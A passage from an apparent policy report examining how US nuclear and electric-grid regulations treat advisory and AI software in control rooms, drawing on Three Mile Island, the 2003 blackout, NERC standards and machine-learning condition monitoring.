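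This scale mixes two questions, how much harm the software could do and who decides. The first mainly separates level 1 from level 2, and the second separates level 2 from level 3. A plant that places its tool at level 1 is therefore judging the tool's safety consequences, and the plan does not specify who checks that judgement. The regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom kept the two questions apart in a 2024 paper on AI principles. Dennis (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*, summarised that paper as sorting AI by the significance of its failure as well as by its autonomy. Neither the 2024 paper nor the NRC's plan is binding. The plan belongs to a series of staff reports that, by the agency's own notice, cannot contain legal requirements.

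### Five hard cases

The table places five kinds of control room software on the two scales. The placements are judgements, and the scales stop being useful where the placements are uncertain.

| Software | Ten-level scale | NRC level | Moves "controls" under 50.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list of options | 2 or 3 | 2 | No |
| One recommendation with a countdown | 4, or 6 if the software acts at zero | 2 or 3 | Only if it acts at zero and the action changes reactivity or power |
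| Alarm filter that hides messages | No clear place | Unclear | No |
| Computerised procedure that picks the next step | 4, or 5 if it also sends the command | 2, or between 2 and 3 | Possibly, if it sends commands |
| Language model that drafts the procedure | No clear place | 1 or 2 | No |

A ranked list can limit the operator's choice, even though it looks like the mildest of these forms of advice. The operator picks from several options, but the program has already dropped those it scored poorly, and an operator with ninety seconds to spare may never think of them. A complete list in alphabetical order leaves far more of the decision to the operator than a list of three with percentages beside them, although both are plainly advice.

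Whether a countdown is advisory depends on what happens at zero. A clock that shows how long the crew has before a tank runs dry only reports a deadline set by the plant. If the program opens a valve at zero, it is no longer advisory, and if that action directly changes reactivity or power, the owner would seem to be letting something other than a licensed operator manipulate the controls. If the recommendation disappears at zero, it is still legally advice, but a designer who allows ten seconds instead of sixty has largely decided whether anyone can vet it, and vetting defines the NRC's level 2.

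An alarm filter doesn't fit well on the ten-level scale because it recommends nothing. The NRC's levels don't fit it well either, since level 1 excludes software that could affect safety and level 2 assumes a recommendation that a person can examine, whereas nobody can examine a message that never appeared. The four-stage model can classify the filter as heavy automation of information gathering, whatever happens at the later stages. Human-factors guidance used in control room reviews separates filtering, which removes a message altogether, from suppression, which leaves it available on request. The difference matters here because an operator who suspects a problem can still look up a suppressed message.

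The NRC's plan also distinguishes automation from autonomy. Automation, such as a reactor protection system, follows rules written beforehand, whereas an autonomous system learns from data both when to act and what to do. By that definition, a filter trained on past alarms would be autonomous in selecting what operators see, even though it moves no equipment.

Computerised procedures come in three standard types. The simplest is an electronic copy of the paper procedure. The second reads plant data, works out whether a step's conditions are met and shows the operator where to go next. The third can also send commands to equipment. Crews normally follow emergency procedures step by step, so software that picks the step strongly influences what they do. There is also a strong case for using such software, because a tired crew can misread a branch in a paper flowchart. When an operator presses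 "accept" and the program then moves equipment, the most natural reading of 50.54 is that the operator manipulated the control, just as if they had turned a switch. That reading fits well only if the operator checked the plant data before accepting.

A language model that drafts a procedure is the furthest of the five from the control panels, but its output can shape what every crew does for years. It also leaves the most time for checking. Engineers can review a draft over weeks, crews can try it on the simulator, and a change to an emergency procedure may need a 50.59 evaluation, while an operator with a live recommendation has none of these checks. The checking could be weaker if the same technology also writes the paperwork, because software might then draft both a procedure and the argument that the procedure needs no outside review. The agenda in the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial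 Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* includes a September 2025 talk by Brad Fox of Nuclearn on how AI is transforming "50.59 applicability", licensing and engineering documentation.

### Three Mile Island

The accident that did most to shape American control rooms began at about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, the turbine tripped, and pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and about eight seconds into the event the protection system scrammed the reactor, both as designed. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open.

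When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had shut, but it was still open and cooling water kept pouring out. The light showed only whether the valve's actuator had electric power. When it went out, the plant had sent the signal to close, but no instrument on the panel showed directly whether the valve had closed.

About two minutes in, falling pressure triggered the emergency cooling pumps, which began to force in around 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel, so they judged it from the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system that normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. The level there was rising, and their training had taught them never to let the tank fill completely, because pressure is hard to keep within safe limits without the steam cushion. So within a few minutes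 they shut off one emergency pump and cut the other back to a trickle. But the level was rising because of the open valve at the top of the tank and steam forming elsewhere in the system, even though the core was losing water.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest, and the printer that logged them fell hours behind. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, a sign that the valve was open, but it had been leaking before the accident and the operators blamed the heat on that. Pressure was also low, when a nearly full system should have had high pressure. Over the next hour and a half the crew turned off the main coolant pumps, which were vibrating because they were pumping steam along with the water. A recently arrived supervisor had a backup valve closed at 6:22, almost two and a half hours after the start.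 By then the top of the core had been uncovered, and about half of the core eventually melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

The presidential commission that investigated the Three Mile Island accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling running. The commission also blamed the training, the procedures, the control room's design and the regulator. Eighteen months earlier, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, a relief valve had also stuck open and operators had also cut back emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that had supplied both reactors then urged it to send its customers clear instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island in time.

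Both sides of the argument about advisory software can use this history. The operators had full authority and used it, but their decisions depended on a light and a gauge that nobody would have called controls. The definition of controls in 50.2 fits the accident badly anyway, since the chain reaction had stopped within seconds and the loss of cooling ruined the core. On the other side, the automatic system responded correctly and the operators overrode it. A program that detected the combination of hot pipework, low pressure and a rising pressuriser level, or that found the Davis-Besse report in time, might have saved the reactor. It also seems too strong to conclude that the light determined what the crew did, since their training gave so much weight to the pressuriser reading.

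### A display that was required but not safety-related

The NRC's response included two new kinds of advice, one of which came from a person. Plants had to put a shift technical adviser on duty, someone with engineering training who would assess abnormal events for the shift supervisor and would have no duty to work the controls. The NRC set requirements for the adviser's education and training, so it plainly thought a purely advisory role could be important enough to regulate.

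The other was the safety parameter display system, a computer display that gathers the most important readings in one place so that the crew can judge the plant's condition quickly. The NRC set the main requirements for it in December 1982. The display had to run continuously in a place convenient to the operators and cover at least five subjects: reactivity control, core cooling, the integrity of the reactor coolant system, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building. Owners had to write an analysis showing why their chosen readings were enough, and had to follow accepted human-factors principles in designing the screens.

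The NRC let owners build the display to non-safety standards, so it did not have to survive an earthquake or keep working after any single failure. The agency reasoned that operators already had qualified instruments for running the plant safely and that the display only supplemented them. The agency attached two conditions that are directly relevant to AI advisers. Owners had to isolate the display electrically from the safety systems, as they must with any tool that reads a safety channel. They also had to write procedures for assessing the plant with and without the display and train operators to respond to accidents both ways.

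The condition that crews train without the display is the closest precedent in reactor regulation for an advisory program that crews might come to depend on. No comparable general condition applies to an AI adviser that an owner buys today. The precedent has limits. Many of the displays worked poorly at first, and in 1986 the NRC warned owners about malfunctions, including some that could mislead operators. In 1989 it asked all owners to certify that their displays met the requirements or explain what they would do about it. The conditions also dealt better with a blank screen than with a wrong reading. A crew that has practised without the display can carry on when it fails, but a plausible false reading gives them no reason to stop using the display, and they would find the error only by comparing the reading with the qualified instruments.

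At many plants designed by Westinghouse, the display does more than show readings. It also runs the logic of "status trees", which are short series of yes-or-no questions about readings such as core temperature. A red result is an instruction to the crew to switch to a different procedure. The answers can be checked by hand against known limits, which is the main difference from a language model, whose reasoning nobody can specify in advance.

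### What the 2024 assessment looked for

The review that found potential gaps in 71 of the NRC's regulatory guides began in June 2023. The Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas, did the work, and the report came out in October 2024. The review covered the regulations and more than 500 guides, according to the NRC.

The contractors started with the guides because these are often more detailed than the regulations. Nuclear Engineering International lists the three questions they put to each one. Could AI be used within the guide's scope? Was the guide flexible enough to allow it? And did it give adequate guidance for evaluating it? They then searched the regulations for conflicts with the gaps they had found. The 71 guides, about one in seven, fell into these groups:

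1. *Implied manual actions.* The guide assumes that a person will take an action or perform a task.
2. *Special computations.* AI could do the calculation, but the guide is too thin to judge the result.
3. *Preoperational and initial testing.* Test programmes may leave out AI, including tests of how it malfunctions and whether it fails safely.
4. *Habitability under autonomous operation.* Rules that keep the control room fit for people might need to concentrate on protecting equipment instead.
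5. *Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting.* The guide assumes that people do this routine work. This group contains the most guides.
6. *Software for safety-related uses.* Existing guidance works for AI too, but may need a supplement.
7. *Radiation safety support.* Language models could take over tasks that the guides give to certified professionals.
8. *Training and human factors.* Operators' jobs may change, and it is unclear whether their training should then cover only what people still control, or whether AI systems need a switch for handing control back.

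The group on implied manual actions concerns the line between advice and control. Many guides mention operators or technicians in passing. For instance, a guide might describe how an operator switches a pump to another water supply. If AI did the switching with no person involved, the plant would no longer match the guide, though perhaps nobody meant to require a person to do it. The contractors saw the main potential for conflict with AI in regulations that explicitly or implicitly involve human action. They also found that most requirements specify only that an action must be done, not who must do it. The regulations on calculations were similarly flexible, except those on emergency core cooling and fracture toughness, which call for physics-based models.

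The category covers only cases in which software replaces the person, so it misses advisory tools, which leave the person in place. If the guide says that an operator switches the pump, and the operator does so because a screen recommended it, the plant still matches the guide. Drawing the line there is defensible, since the operator is trained and can refuse. But a guide that assumes a human action may also assume that the person decided on it by reading the instruments unaided, and that assumption can fail even when the action is carried out exactly as written. The group on training and human factors comes closer to this problem, but its questions are mostly about AI that has taken over some of the operating.

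The contractors suggested writing new guides instead of amending the 71 existing ones. The new guides would cover matters common to many uses: data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and documentation for computations and predictions. Fail-safe design would include detecting when a system receives data very unlike the data its developers used, and catching anomalous outputs before errors spread. A control room adviser could include both, although the proposal was aimed at safety systems. The contractors also recommended studying other agencies and running a pilot programme.

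The NRC's staff presented the findings at a public workshop in September 2024. About 430 people from 12 countries took part, according to Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop*. Industry representatives asked for regulatory sandboxes where they and the NRC could work through the use of AI tools in safety-related applications, which already face the most review.

### The working group's choice

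The NRC working group that considered the contractors' recommendations reported on September 24, 2025. Dennis's slides show that it favoured five of the nine options it discussed: a staff technical report, a research information letter, interim staff guidance, a desk guide for staff, and one universal regulatory guide on AI. The four less desirable options were revising the existing guides one by one, relying on consensus AI standards, keeping the status quo, and new rulemaking. The slides list rulemaking last, although the numbering may not be a ranking.

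The working group based its preference for guidance on the uses of AI it knew of and on how mature the technology was in the nuclear sector. Guidance is quicker to write and easier to correct than a rule, which matters when the subject changes every few months. The group also wanted each technical area to choose its own form of guidance, since a desk guide might suit inspectors but be useless for a cybersecurity plan. However, none of the five preferred options can change a legal definition. Guidance could have inspectors ask how a crew uses its adviser, but it could not make the adviser a control or require an owner to train people without it.

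Work on how to evaluate machine learning for condition monitoring is well advanced. Argonne and Sandia national laboratories have been running a tabletop exercise on it with the NRC, and the agenda of the NRC's March 2026 symposium included a review of the draft report. The exercise is meant to give staff ways to evaluate several kinds of use, but it starts with equipment health rather than advice to operators during an event.

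The seventh workshop was set for September 15, 2026. In the meeting notice, the NRC (2026) promised progress updates on regulatory considerations and said it would post the slides. In August, most of the speakers and topics were still undecided. The NRC's web page on preparing for the technology, updated on November 5, lists no new guide. It still describes the 2024 assessment as a foundation for future work on particular applications and for possible updates to guidance and inspection.

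## How grid rules treat software that advises operators

The grid has no equivalent of the safety-related class. Utilities do not divide control-room software into credited and uncredited, no federal agency licenses a program before operators use it, and a company that buys an advisory tool has no 50.59 evaluation to write. Mandatory standards instead set out what the companies running the grid must achieve, and auditors check afterwards whether they did. An AI adviser therefore comes under the rules through the job it helps with. (The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, has a category for AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply.)

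The standards assign duties by role. A transmission operator runs the high-voltage lines in its area, a balancing authority keeps generation matched to demand, and a reliability coordinator watches a wider region and can order the others to act. One organisation may hold several of these roles.

### August 14, 2003

NERC's rules were voluntary when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. Congress responded in 2005 with section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which provides for mandatory standards. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) explains that FERC can enforce these standards itself or through NERC. Fines can exceed a million dollars a day for each violation.

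The final report of the joint US-Canadian task force, published in April 2004, traced the blackout's start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the lines. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest ISO (MISO). FirstEnergy's alarm program and MISO's state estimator both failed that afternoon, though neither could operate grid equipment. A state estimator works out the voltages and flows across the grid from incomplete and slightly inconsistent measurements. Contingency analysis, which simulates the loss of each important line or generator, starts from the estimator's results and is of little use without them.

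The main events, in Eastern Daylight Time, were these:

- **12:15.** MISO's state estimator stopped producing usable results because its model still showed a line in Indiana as in service after it had tripped. An analyst corrected the model and got a good result at about 13:00, then went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on.
- **13:31.** A FirstEnergy generating unit near Cleveland tripped, so the area had to import more power.
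- **14:14.** FirstEnergy's alarm program froze. Nothing on the operators' screens told them so.
- **14:40.** MISO staff noticed that the estimator was idle and restarted it. It failed again, because another Ohio line had tripped at 14:02 and the model did not include the change.
- **14:54.** The backup server that had taken over FirstEnergy's alarm program failed as well. Computer staff restarted the main server by 15:08 but did not check with the operators whether the alarms had come back.
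- **15:05 to 15:41.** Three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and tripped, one after another. None was carrying more than its emergency rating.
- **16:04.** MISO's tools were back in full automatic operation.
- **16:06.** A fourth 345-kilovolt line tripped from overload, and the cascade began. By 16:13 it was mostly over.

FirstEnergy's operators still had live readings. A crew that knew its alarms had failed would have checked the readings by hand, but these operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was normal. A neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, and other calls followed. The operators discounted them because their own screens showed no alarm, and they did not begin to conclude that the computer was at fault until about 15:42. The investigators calculated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland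 and Akron before the fourth line tripped would have prevented the cascade. The operators had the authority to make that cut but did not know it was needed.

Besides the software failure, the task force blamed untrimmed trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system's weaknesses, and weak support from the regional bodies. FirstEnergy did not regularly run contingency analysis, so working alarms might not have been enough to prevent the blackout. The blackout is weak evidence about bad advice, since nothing gave the operators a wrong recommendation, but much better evidence about dependence on software. Although the software controlled no equipment, its failure to raise alarms affected what the crew did for an hour and a half.

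### An assessment every 30 minutes

NERC's *TOP-001-6* requires transmission operators to carry out a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes, and a companion standard, IRO-008, requires the same of reliability coordinators. If the rule had applied in 2003, MISO's good result from about 13:00 would have met the requirement only until about 13:30, and its staff would then have had to find another way to assess the system.

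NERC defines a Real-time Assessment as an evaluation of existing and potential conditions using real-time data. The inputs include demand, generation, outages, equipment ratings and the state of the protection systems. The definition does not specify a method. NERC's *Real-time Assessment* (2017), guidance that auditors defer to, accepts advanced software, simpler calculations and results from outside companies. A machine-learning program that predicted the effect of losing each line could in principle do the assessment without anyone's prior approval, if it used the required inputs and matched actual conditions closely enough.

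The guidance is most detailed on what to do when the tools fail. A transmission operator can rely on its reliability coordinator's tools, run offline studies updated with current data, or, if it has lost everything, send staff to selected substations to read the instruments and phone in the numbers. *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, describes the assessment as something people do, and they must still do it if the software goes down. In NERC's *Real-time Assessments* (2021), FERC and NERC staff recommend that companies decide in advance when to switch to a backup method, for example after 10 or 15 minutes, and drill their staff on it. This resembles the NRC's condition that reactor crews train without the safety parameter display, but for the grid it is a best practice, not a requirement.

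The evidence a company must keep doesn't have to show that a person made the assessment. Under TOP-001-6, dated computer logs showing when the assessment ran can be enough. Such a log shows that a program finished, but not whether an operator opened or studied the result.

Other parts of the standard seem to address what went wrong on August 14. A company must tell its reliability coordinator about unplanned failures of monitoring or assessment tools that last 30 minutes or more. System operators must have the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of those tools, so computer staff cannot take one down for an upgrade without an operator's approval.

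### Who judges whether the analysis is good

TOP-010, for transmission operators and balancing authorities, and IRO-018, for reliability coordinators, directly address the quality of what operators see. Both follow the same pattern. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)*, for example, has three requirements.

A coordinator must have a procedure for judging the quality of its real-time data and indicating that quality to the system operator. It must have another procedure, with its own criteria, for judging the quality of the analysis in its assessments. It must also have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails, which FirstEnergy's crew lacked.

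The middle requirement, on analysis, matters most for AI and is looser than the one on data. FERC had NERC raise the data requirement's risk rating from medium to high, while the analysis requirement stayed at medium. Each company writes its own criteria. In *Real-time Assessment Quality of Analysis* (2019), NERC explained that a company need not show its quality indication to system operators, because support engineers sometimes watch the results instead. The same guidance describes operators as "highly dependent" on these tools and calls it extremely important that they recognise wrong results.

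NERC's sample criteria suit conventional software. One is bus mismatch, the gap between the power the model shows flowing into a substation and the power flowing out. The two must balance, so a large gap reveals a bad solution even when the right answer is unknown. Other criteria count the simulated outages the program failed to solve or the steps it took to reach an answer. A trained model that maps readings straight to a verdict may give none of these signals. It always returns an answer, in the same number of steps, even when conditions are unlike anything in its training data. A company could compensate by rerunning a sample of cases through a conventional solver, or by having the model predict full flows and checking that they balance, but the standards leave that choice to the company.

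Under IRO-018, the severity of a violation depends on how many of the three required elements are missing from the company's procedure, or on whether the company carried out a procedure at all. A company that follows its own steps does not commit a violation, even if the result is bad. The alarm monitor has a similar limit. It detects a failed processor, but it would miss an AI filter that wrongly hides an important alarm, because the filter is still running normally.

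The rules for operators are stricter, though they contain little about particular tools. Another standard, PER-003, requires companies to fill their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators, who keep the certificate through continuing education. Unlike a reactor licence, the certificate is not tied to one site or its equipment. PER-005 covers training on local tools. It requires each company to list the reliability tasks its operators perform and verify that they can do them. If the company changes a task, it must verify again within six months. An AI adviser could trigger that check, but only if the company decides that the adviser has changed the task.

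### The 15-minute test

The cybersecurity standards are the grid rules that come closest to classifying software. NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards apply to computers that meet its definition of a "BES Cyber Asset", where BES stands for bulk electric system, the high-voltage grid. The definition, as quoted in the Federal Register (2013), covers equipment that would harm the grid "within 15 minutes of its required operation, misoperation, or non-operation" if it were misused, degraded or unavailable. Companies must count the harm even if they have a backup.

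A computer can meet the definition even if it controls no equipment. Suppose a program recommends which power plants should raise or lower their output during an overload. If an attacker altered the recommendations and operators followed them, the overload could worsen within minutes, so the computer running the program would meet the definition. Guidance that NERC published with an earlier version of the standards supports this reading, since it lists alarms and contingency analysis among the functions that companies should consider. A program that plans next month's line maintenance would normally fall outside the definition, because people have far longer than 15 minutes to notice a mistake.

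Because of this, the test depends more on operators' reliance on a tool than the NRC's definition of safety-related equipment does. Corrupting a tool can cause harm within 15 minutes if operators follow its advice at once, but not if they ignore it. A program could therefore come into scope as operators start to depend on it. Companies must review their lists at least every 15 months, but there is no guidance on how to measure dependence, and a tool that operators treat as a second opinion is easy to leave off.

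Once a computer is in scope, the protection it must have depends mainly on how important its control centre is. The duties at larger centres include running background checks on people with access, securing network boundaries, installing security patches promptly, recording software changes, keeping recovery plans and checking suppliers. These duties protect the software from tampering or loss, but none requires anyone to check whether its advice is right, so a company can comply fully even if the software is wrong.

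The standards affect which AI tools reach the control room. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the standards limit ERCOT's use of cloud services and that NERC may need to revise its definitions to accommodate protected computers in the cloud. Many commercial language models run in the cloud, so companies have a reason to keep assistants built on them out of live operations. ERCOT also noted that data it had not considered sensitive might need more security and redundancy once critical operational decisions depended on it.

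### How much authority each tool has

Contingency analysis advises operators, but grid rules can require them to act on its results. TOP-001-6 requires a transmission operator to start its plan for dealing with any exceedance of the system's operating limits that its monitoring or assessment identifies, including a result showing that losing one line would overload another beyond those limits. An operator who suspects a false result can investigate, but the company must be ready to explain to an auditor why nobody acted. Acting on a false result usually costs money, because the operator runs more expensive power plants to relieve a line that was never in danger. The standards therefore push operators to follow the tool, which makes good sense for a physics-based program with a long record but much less for a new one.

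Forecasts have no such legal force, but operators depend heavily on them. Control centres use predictions of demand, wind and sunshine to decide how many power plants to start and how much spare capacity, or reserve, to hold. ERCOT already uses machine learning to forecast how much energy the batteries on its system hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The tools make forecasts for two hours, a day and a week ahead and update them hourly. ERCOT calculates its reserve needs once a year, but the annual figure sometimes falls short, and ERCOT thinks machine learning could forecast those needs closer to the time.

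Operators cannot measure tomorrow's demand, so their practical defence against a bad forecast is to hold extra reserve. On December 23, 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott, demand on the mid-Atlantic grid run by PJM exceeded PJM's forecast by several thousand megawatts while many generators failed in the cold. PJM avoided blackouts, but had little capacity to spare. The generator failures were the larger problem, but PJM had also relied on the forecast in deciding how many plants to have ready.

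Dispatch software goes furthest beyond advice. In the organised electricity markets, a program computes the cheapest safe output for each power plant about every five minutes, using the plants' price offers, the expected demand and the limits of the lines. It sends the results to the plants electronically, without a person approving each one. Operators can change the inputs or phone a plant with different orders. This is about level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, at which the machine acts and then reports. A demand forecast that counts as advice on an operator's screen helps determine the plants' instructions when it is fed into the dispatch program.

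ERCOT staff found that wrong input data caused most pricing anomalies in the real-time market, and that their rule-based checks were slow and prone to error. Some problems could go undetected for more than six months. ERCOT is developing a machine-learning tool to find them faster, which would check conventional software rather than replace it. The anomalies were errors in prices, not near-blackouts, but they arose in the process where software has the most authority and people look at individual results the least.

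NERC's glossary defines an "Operating Instruction" as a command by operating personnel to change or preserve the state of the grid, and excludes discussion of possible options. An AI recommendation clearly counts as discussion. An automatic dispatch signal fits neither description well, since no person issues it, and plants follow it mainly because of market rules. If an operator phones a power plant and gives an AI recommendation as an instruction, it becomes a command. Whether or not the plant's staff know the idea came from an AI, TOP-001-6 then requires the plant to comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment or legal requirements.

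### Language models in the control room

eGridGPT, which the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) described in 2024, is the best-known design for a language-model assistant in a grid control room. It remains a research project. The model uses operating procedures and system data to suggest an action. A digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the grid, then tests the suggestion, and the operator decides what to do.

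The simulation step is the design's main strength because it checks the language model's suggestions with a method that does not share its weaknesses. If the language model suggests opening a line, an ordinary power-flow calculation can show whether the remaining lines would overload. The simulation cannot find a better action that the language model never suggested, and it depends on an accurate picture of the grid. On August 14, MISO's analysts had good software, but their grid model had one line wrong. A digital twin fed the same data could have approved a dangerous action.

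*Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) relates generative AI to the habits of organisations that run hazardous systems reliably, such as deference to expertise and reluctance to simplify. The slides come from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, now the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR). An assistant that condenses a hundred alarms into two sentences makes it somewhat harder for operators to avoid simplifying, though a crew facing a hundred unsorted alarms would also struggle to avoid it.

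Companies have moved beyond research in less urgent work. The California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid, began a pilot in 2025 with an assistant from the software company OATI that reads outage reports. In 2026 OATI brought together practitioners from organizations including the California ISO and a national laboratory to discuss what is already running. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* acknowledges that a single wrong recommendation can cascade into an outage. Because this account comes from a vendor, it is stronger evidence that control rooms are trying the technology than that the technology works.

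ERCOT's 2025 paper lists real-time advice from language models only as a potential use. In an emergency, such a model might interpret the state of the grid and recommend drastic measures such as cutting customers off. The same paper says that these models have little training data on power systems, lack safety guardrails and do not follow physical principles, and that their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications. It concludes that they show promise as supporting tools under expert oversight. That oversight would be difficult in an emergency, when the expert would have the least time for it.

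ERCOT mostly describes operators as having too little trust in AI. It says power system experts hesitate to follow a model whose reasoning they cannot see, and it attributes its slow adoption of AI partly to this. It hopes that explainable AI will help. One such technique scores how much each input, such as temperature or time of day, contributed to a prediction. This can expose a model that depends on something irrelevant. But a wrong prediction can also come with a list of sensible-looking inputs, and operators who find the list reassuring may check less. A later section describes experiments with operators that bear on which effect is stronger. Unlike the operators ERCOT describes, FirstEnergy's crew trusted their alarms too much.

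NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in November 2024. According to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for community-owned utilities, NERC saw a rush of new products arriving as the grid became more complex. The white paper creates no duties, so transmission operators and balancing authorities remain responsible under TOP-001-6 for acting to keep their areas reliable, whatever their software recommends.

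### What NERC and FERC issued in 2026

NERC's main AI-related action of 2026 concerned data centres as customers. On May 4 it issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at Level 3, its highest grade. The alert sets out essential actions on the risks that large computing loads pose to the grid, but does not cover software that advises operators.

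FERC's March 2026 order on virtualization is more relevant because it changes the rules for the computers that would run such software. It approves 11 revised cybersecurity standards and 18 revised definitions, including that of a BES Cyber Asset, so that companies can use virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers. The revisions take effect on April 1, 2028, though companies can arrange to adopt them earlier, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

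NERC had proposed letting a company decide for itself that a system could not meet certain security requirements, and then choose its own substitute measure. FERC objected that companies would be granting themselves exceptions with no duty to report them. In the order, FERC approved the standards but told NERC to write clear criteria for exceptions, make companies report each use of one, and send FERC an annual summary. Nuclear plant owners have no comparable duty to report the modifications they screen out under 50.59.

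## Predictive maintenance, plant calculations and the sorting of problem reports

Much of the AI that US nuclear plants have bought is used in maintenance and engineering offices, where owners can often install it without reporting it to the NRC. This software checks for early signs of wear, estimates how close the plant will come to its limits and sorts staff reports of faults. The amount of outside review depends mainly on whether the owner uses the output to meet a legal requirement, so programs that use similar mathematics can receive very different levels of review.

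### How a monitoring model finds a failing pump

A conventional alarm compares one reading with one fixed limit. If a pump bearing normally runs at 60 °C and its alarm sits at 90 °C, a rise to 75 °C sets off nothing. Condition monitoring can catch the change earlier because it works out what the temperature should be under present conditions. Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Considerations in the Application of Advanced Condition Monitoring for Inservice Testing*, describe the basic method as estimating the fault-free state of a component and comparing that estimate with the measurements. A typical model works like this:

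1. *Learn normal behaviour.* Engineers train the model on readings from a period when the machine was healthy. The model learns how the readings move together, for instance that bearing temperature rises with the pump's flow and with the temperature of the cooling water.
2. *Predict each sensor.* As new readings arrive, the model calculates what each one should be if the machine is still healthy.
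3. *Compare.* The software subtracts the prediction from the measurement. If the model predicts 62 °C and the sensor shows 75 °C, the difference, or residual, is 13 °C.
4. *Alarm past a threshold.* Residuals are never exactly zero, so engineers choose how large they must be, and often how long they must last, before the software raises an alarm.
5. *Diagnose.* An engineer, a set of rules or a second model matches the pattern of residuals to known faults. One odd temperature reading may mean a bad sensor, while rising temperature and vibration together suggest a worn bearing.

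*Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (Iyengar, 2026), a set of slides from an NRC meeting, includes a case from the equipment supplier Curtiss-Wright, whose software showed that the oil for a bearing was about 20 °F hotter than usual. The oil pump had tripped without an alarm, and the control display still showed it running. The oil cooled once staff started the spare pump. A Curtiss-Wright engineer said at the meeting that bad or unreliable instruments cause most of the software's alarms, according to the NRC's meeting summary, *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026).

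### The NRC's own test

*Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring of Boiling Water Reactor* (Villarreal, Matrachisia et al., 2025) describes a small monitoring system that NRC researchers built to learn what such tools can and can't do. The system monitors recirculation pumps, which drive water through the reactor core. The researchers had no plant data, so they ran a full-scope training simulator at steady full power for about four hours and recorded 46 quantities every second. They used seven of them: reactor power, and the flow and two seal pressures of each of two pumps.

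Their detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. It was trained only on normal operation, so it rebuilds normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The average squared error serves as the alarm signal. The team first set the alarm threshold at the largest error in the normal data, but ordinary variation still caused false alarms, so they doubled the threshold.

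A second network identifies the fault. The team trained it on one-minute simulator runs of six faults: a runaway, an upper seal failure and a lower seal failure on each of two pumps. Each fault appeared at 500 severity levels, from 0.1% to 50%. The network has no category for normal operation and always reports a fault, so it is useful only after the detector has found something wrong.

In 27 hour-long test runs, the system detected and correctly identified every fault. Detection took 7.4 seconds on average and more than 40 in the slowest cases. This is a good result for a narrow task. The faults were all of the six familiar types, began instantaneously, and came from the same simulator as the training data. The simulator's readings are also cleaner than a real plant's. Villarreal and colleagues did not test slow faults or reduced power, and four hours of normal data give little basis for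 estimating how often the detector would raise a false alarm in a year.

The team then simulated a seventh fault, a tube leak in a heat exchanger. The detector could not distinguish the leak from normal operation, and a classifier retrained to include it did worse than the original. The researchers attributed the failure to their choice of readings, none of which captured the leak's effects. Better sensors would help only if engineers had anticipated the fault. The report warns that such gaps could lead staff to make unneeded repairs or miss needed ones.

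### A thousand pump-months

The consequences of an imperfect model depend on what else the plant does to find faults. Suppose a model watches 83 pumps for a year, which is about 1,000 pump-months, and that a fault is developing in 10 of those months. The model detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 2% of healthy months. (These figures are illustrative, not measurements.)

The model finds nine of the ten faults. It also raises about 20 false alarms, which is 2% of the 990 healthy months. Because faults are so rare, fewer than a third of its 29 or so alarms are real, even though it gives the right answer in about 98% of months. Engineers could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the model would then miss more small faults. If a higher threshold halved the false alarms and cut detection to 80%, the model would miss two faults instead of one.

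Suppose the plant already has a periodic inspection that catches 80% of faults and is equally likely to catch a fault whether or not the model caught it.

| What the plant uses | Expected missed faults |
|---|---|
| Inspection only | 2 |
| Model only | 1 |
| Both | 0.2 |

Adding the model cuts the expected misses from 2 to 0.2. If the owner then drops the inspection to save labour, the expected misses rise to 1. This is still fewer than the original 2, so the owner can truthfully report an improvement, even though dropping the inspection gave up nearly half of the possible reduction.

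The figure of 0.2 depends on the inspector and the model missing faults independently. If the inspector's instrument and the model both measure vibration, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the inspection adds less. An inspector who opens the casing is more likely to find what the model can't detect, as the tube leak in the NRC's study shows. The figure also depends on engineers following up every alarm, but people vary in how much they defer to alarms.

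### Adding information or replacing a test

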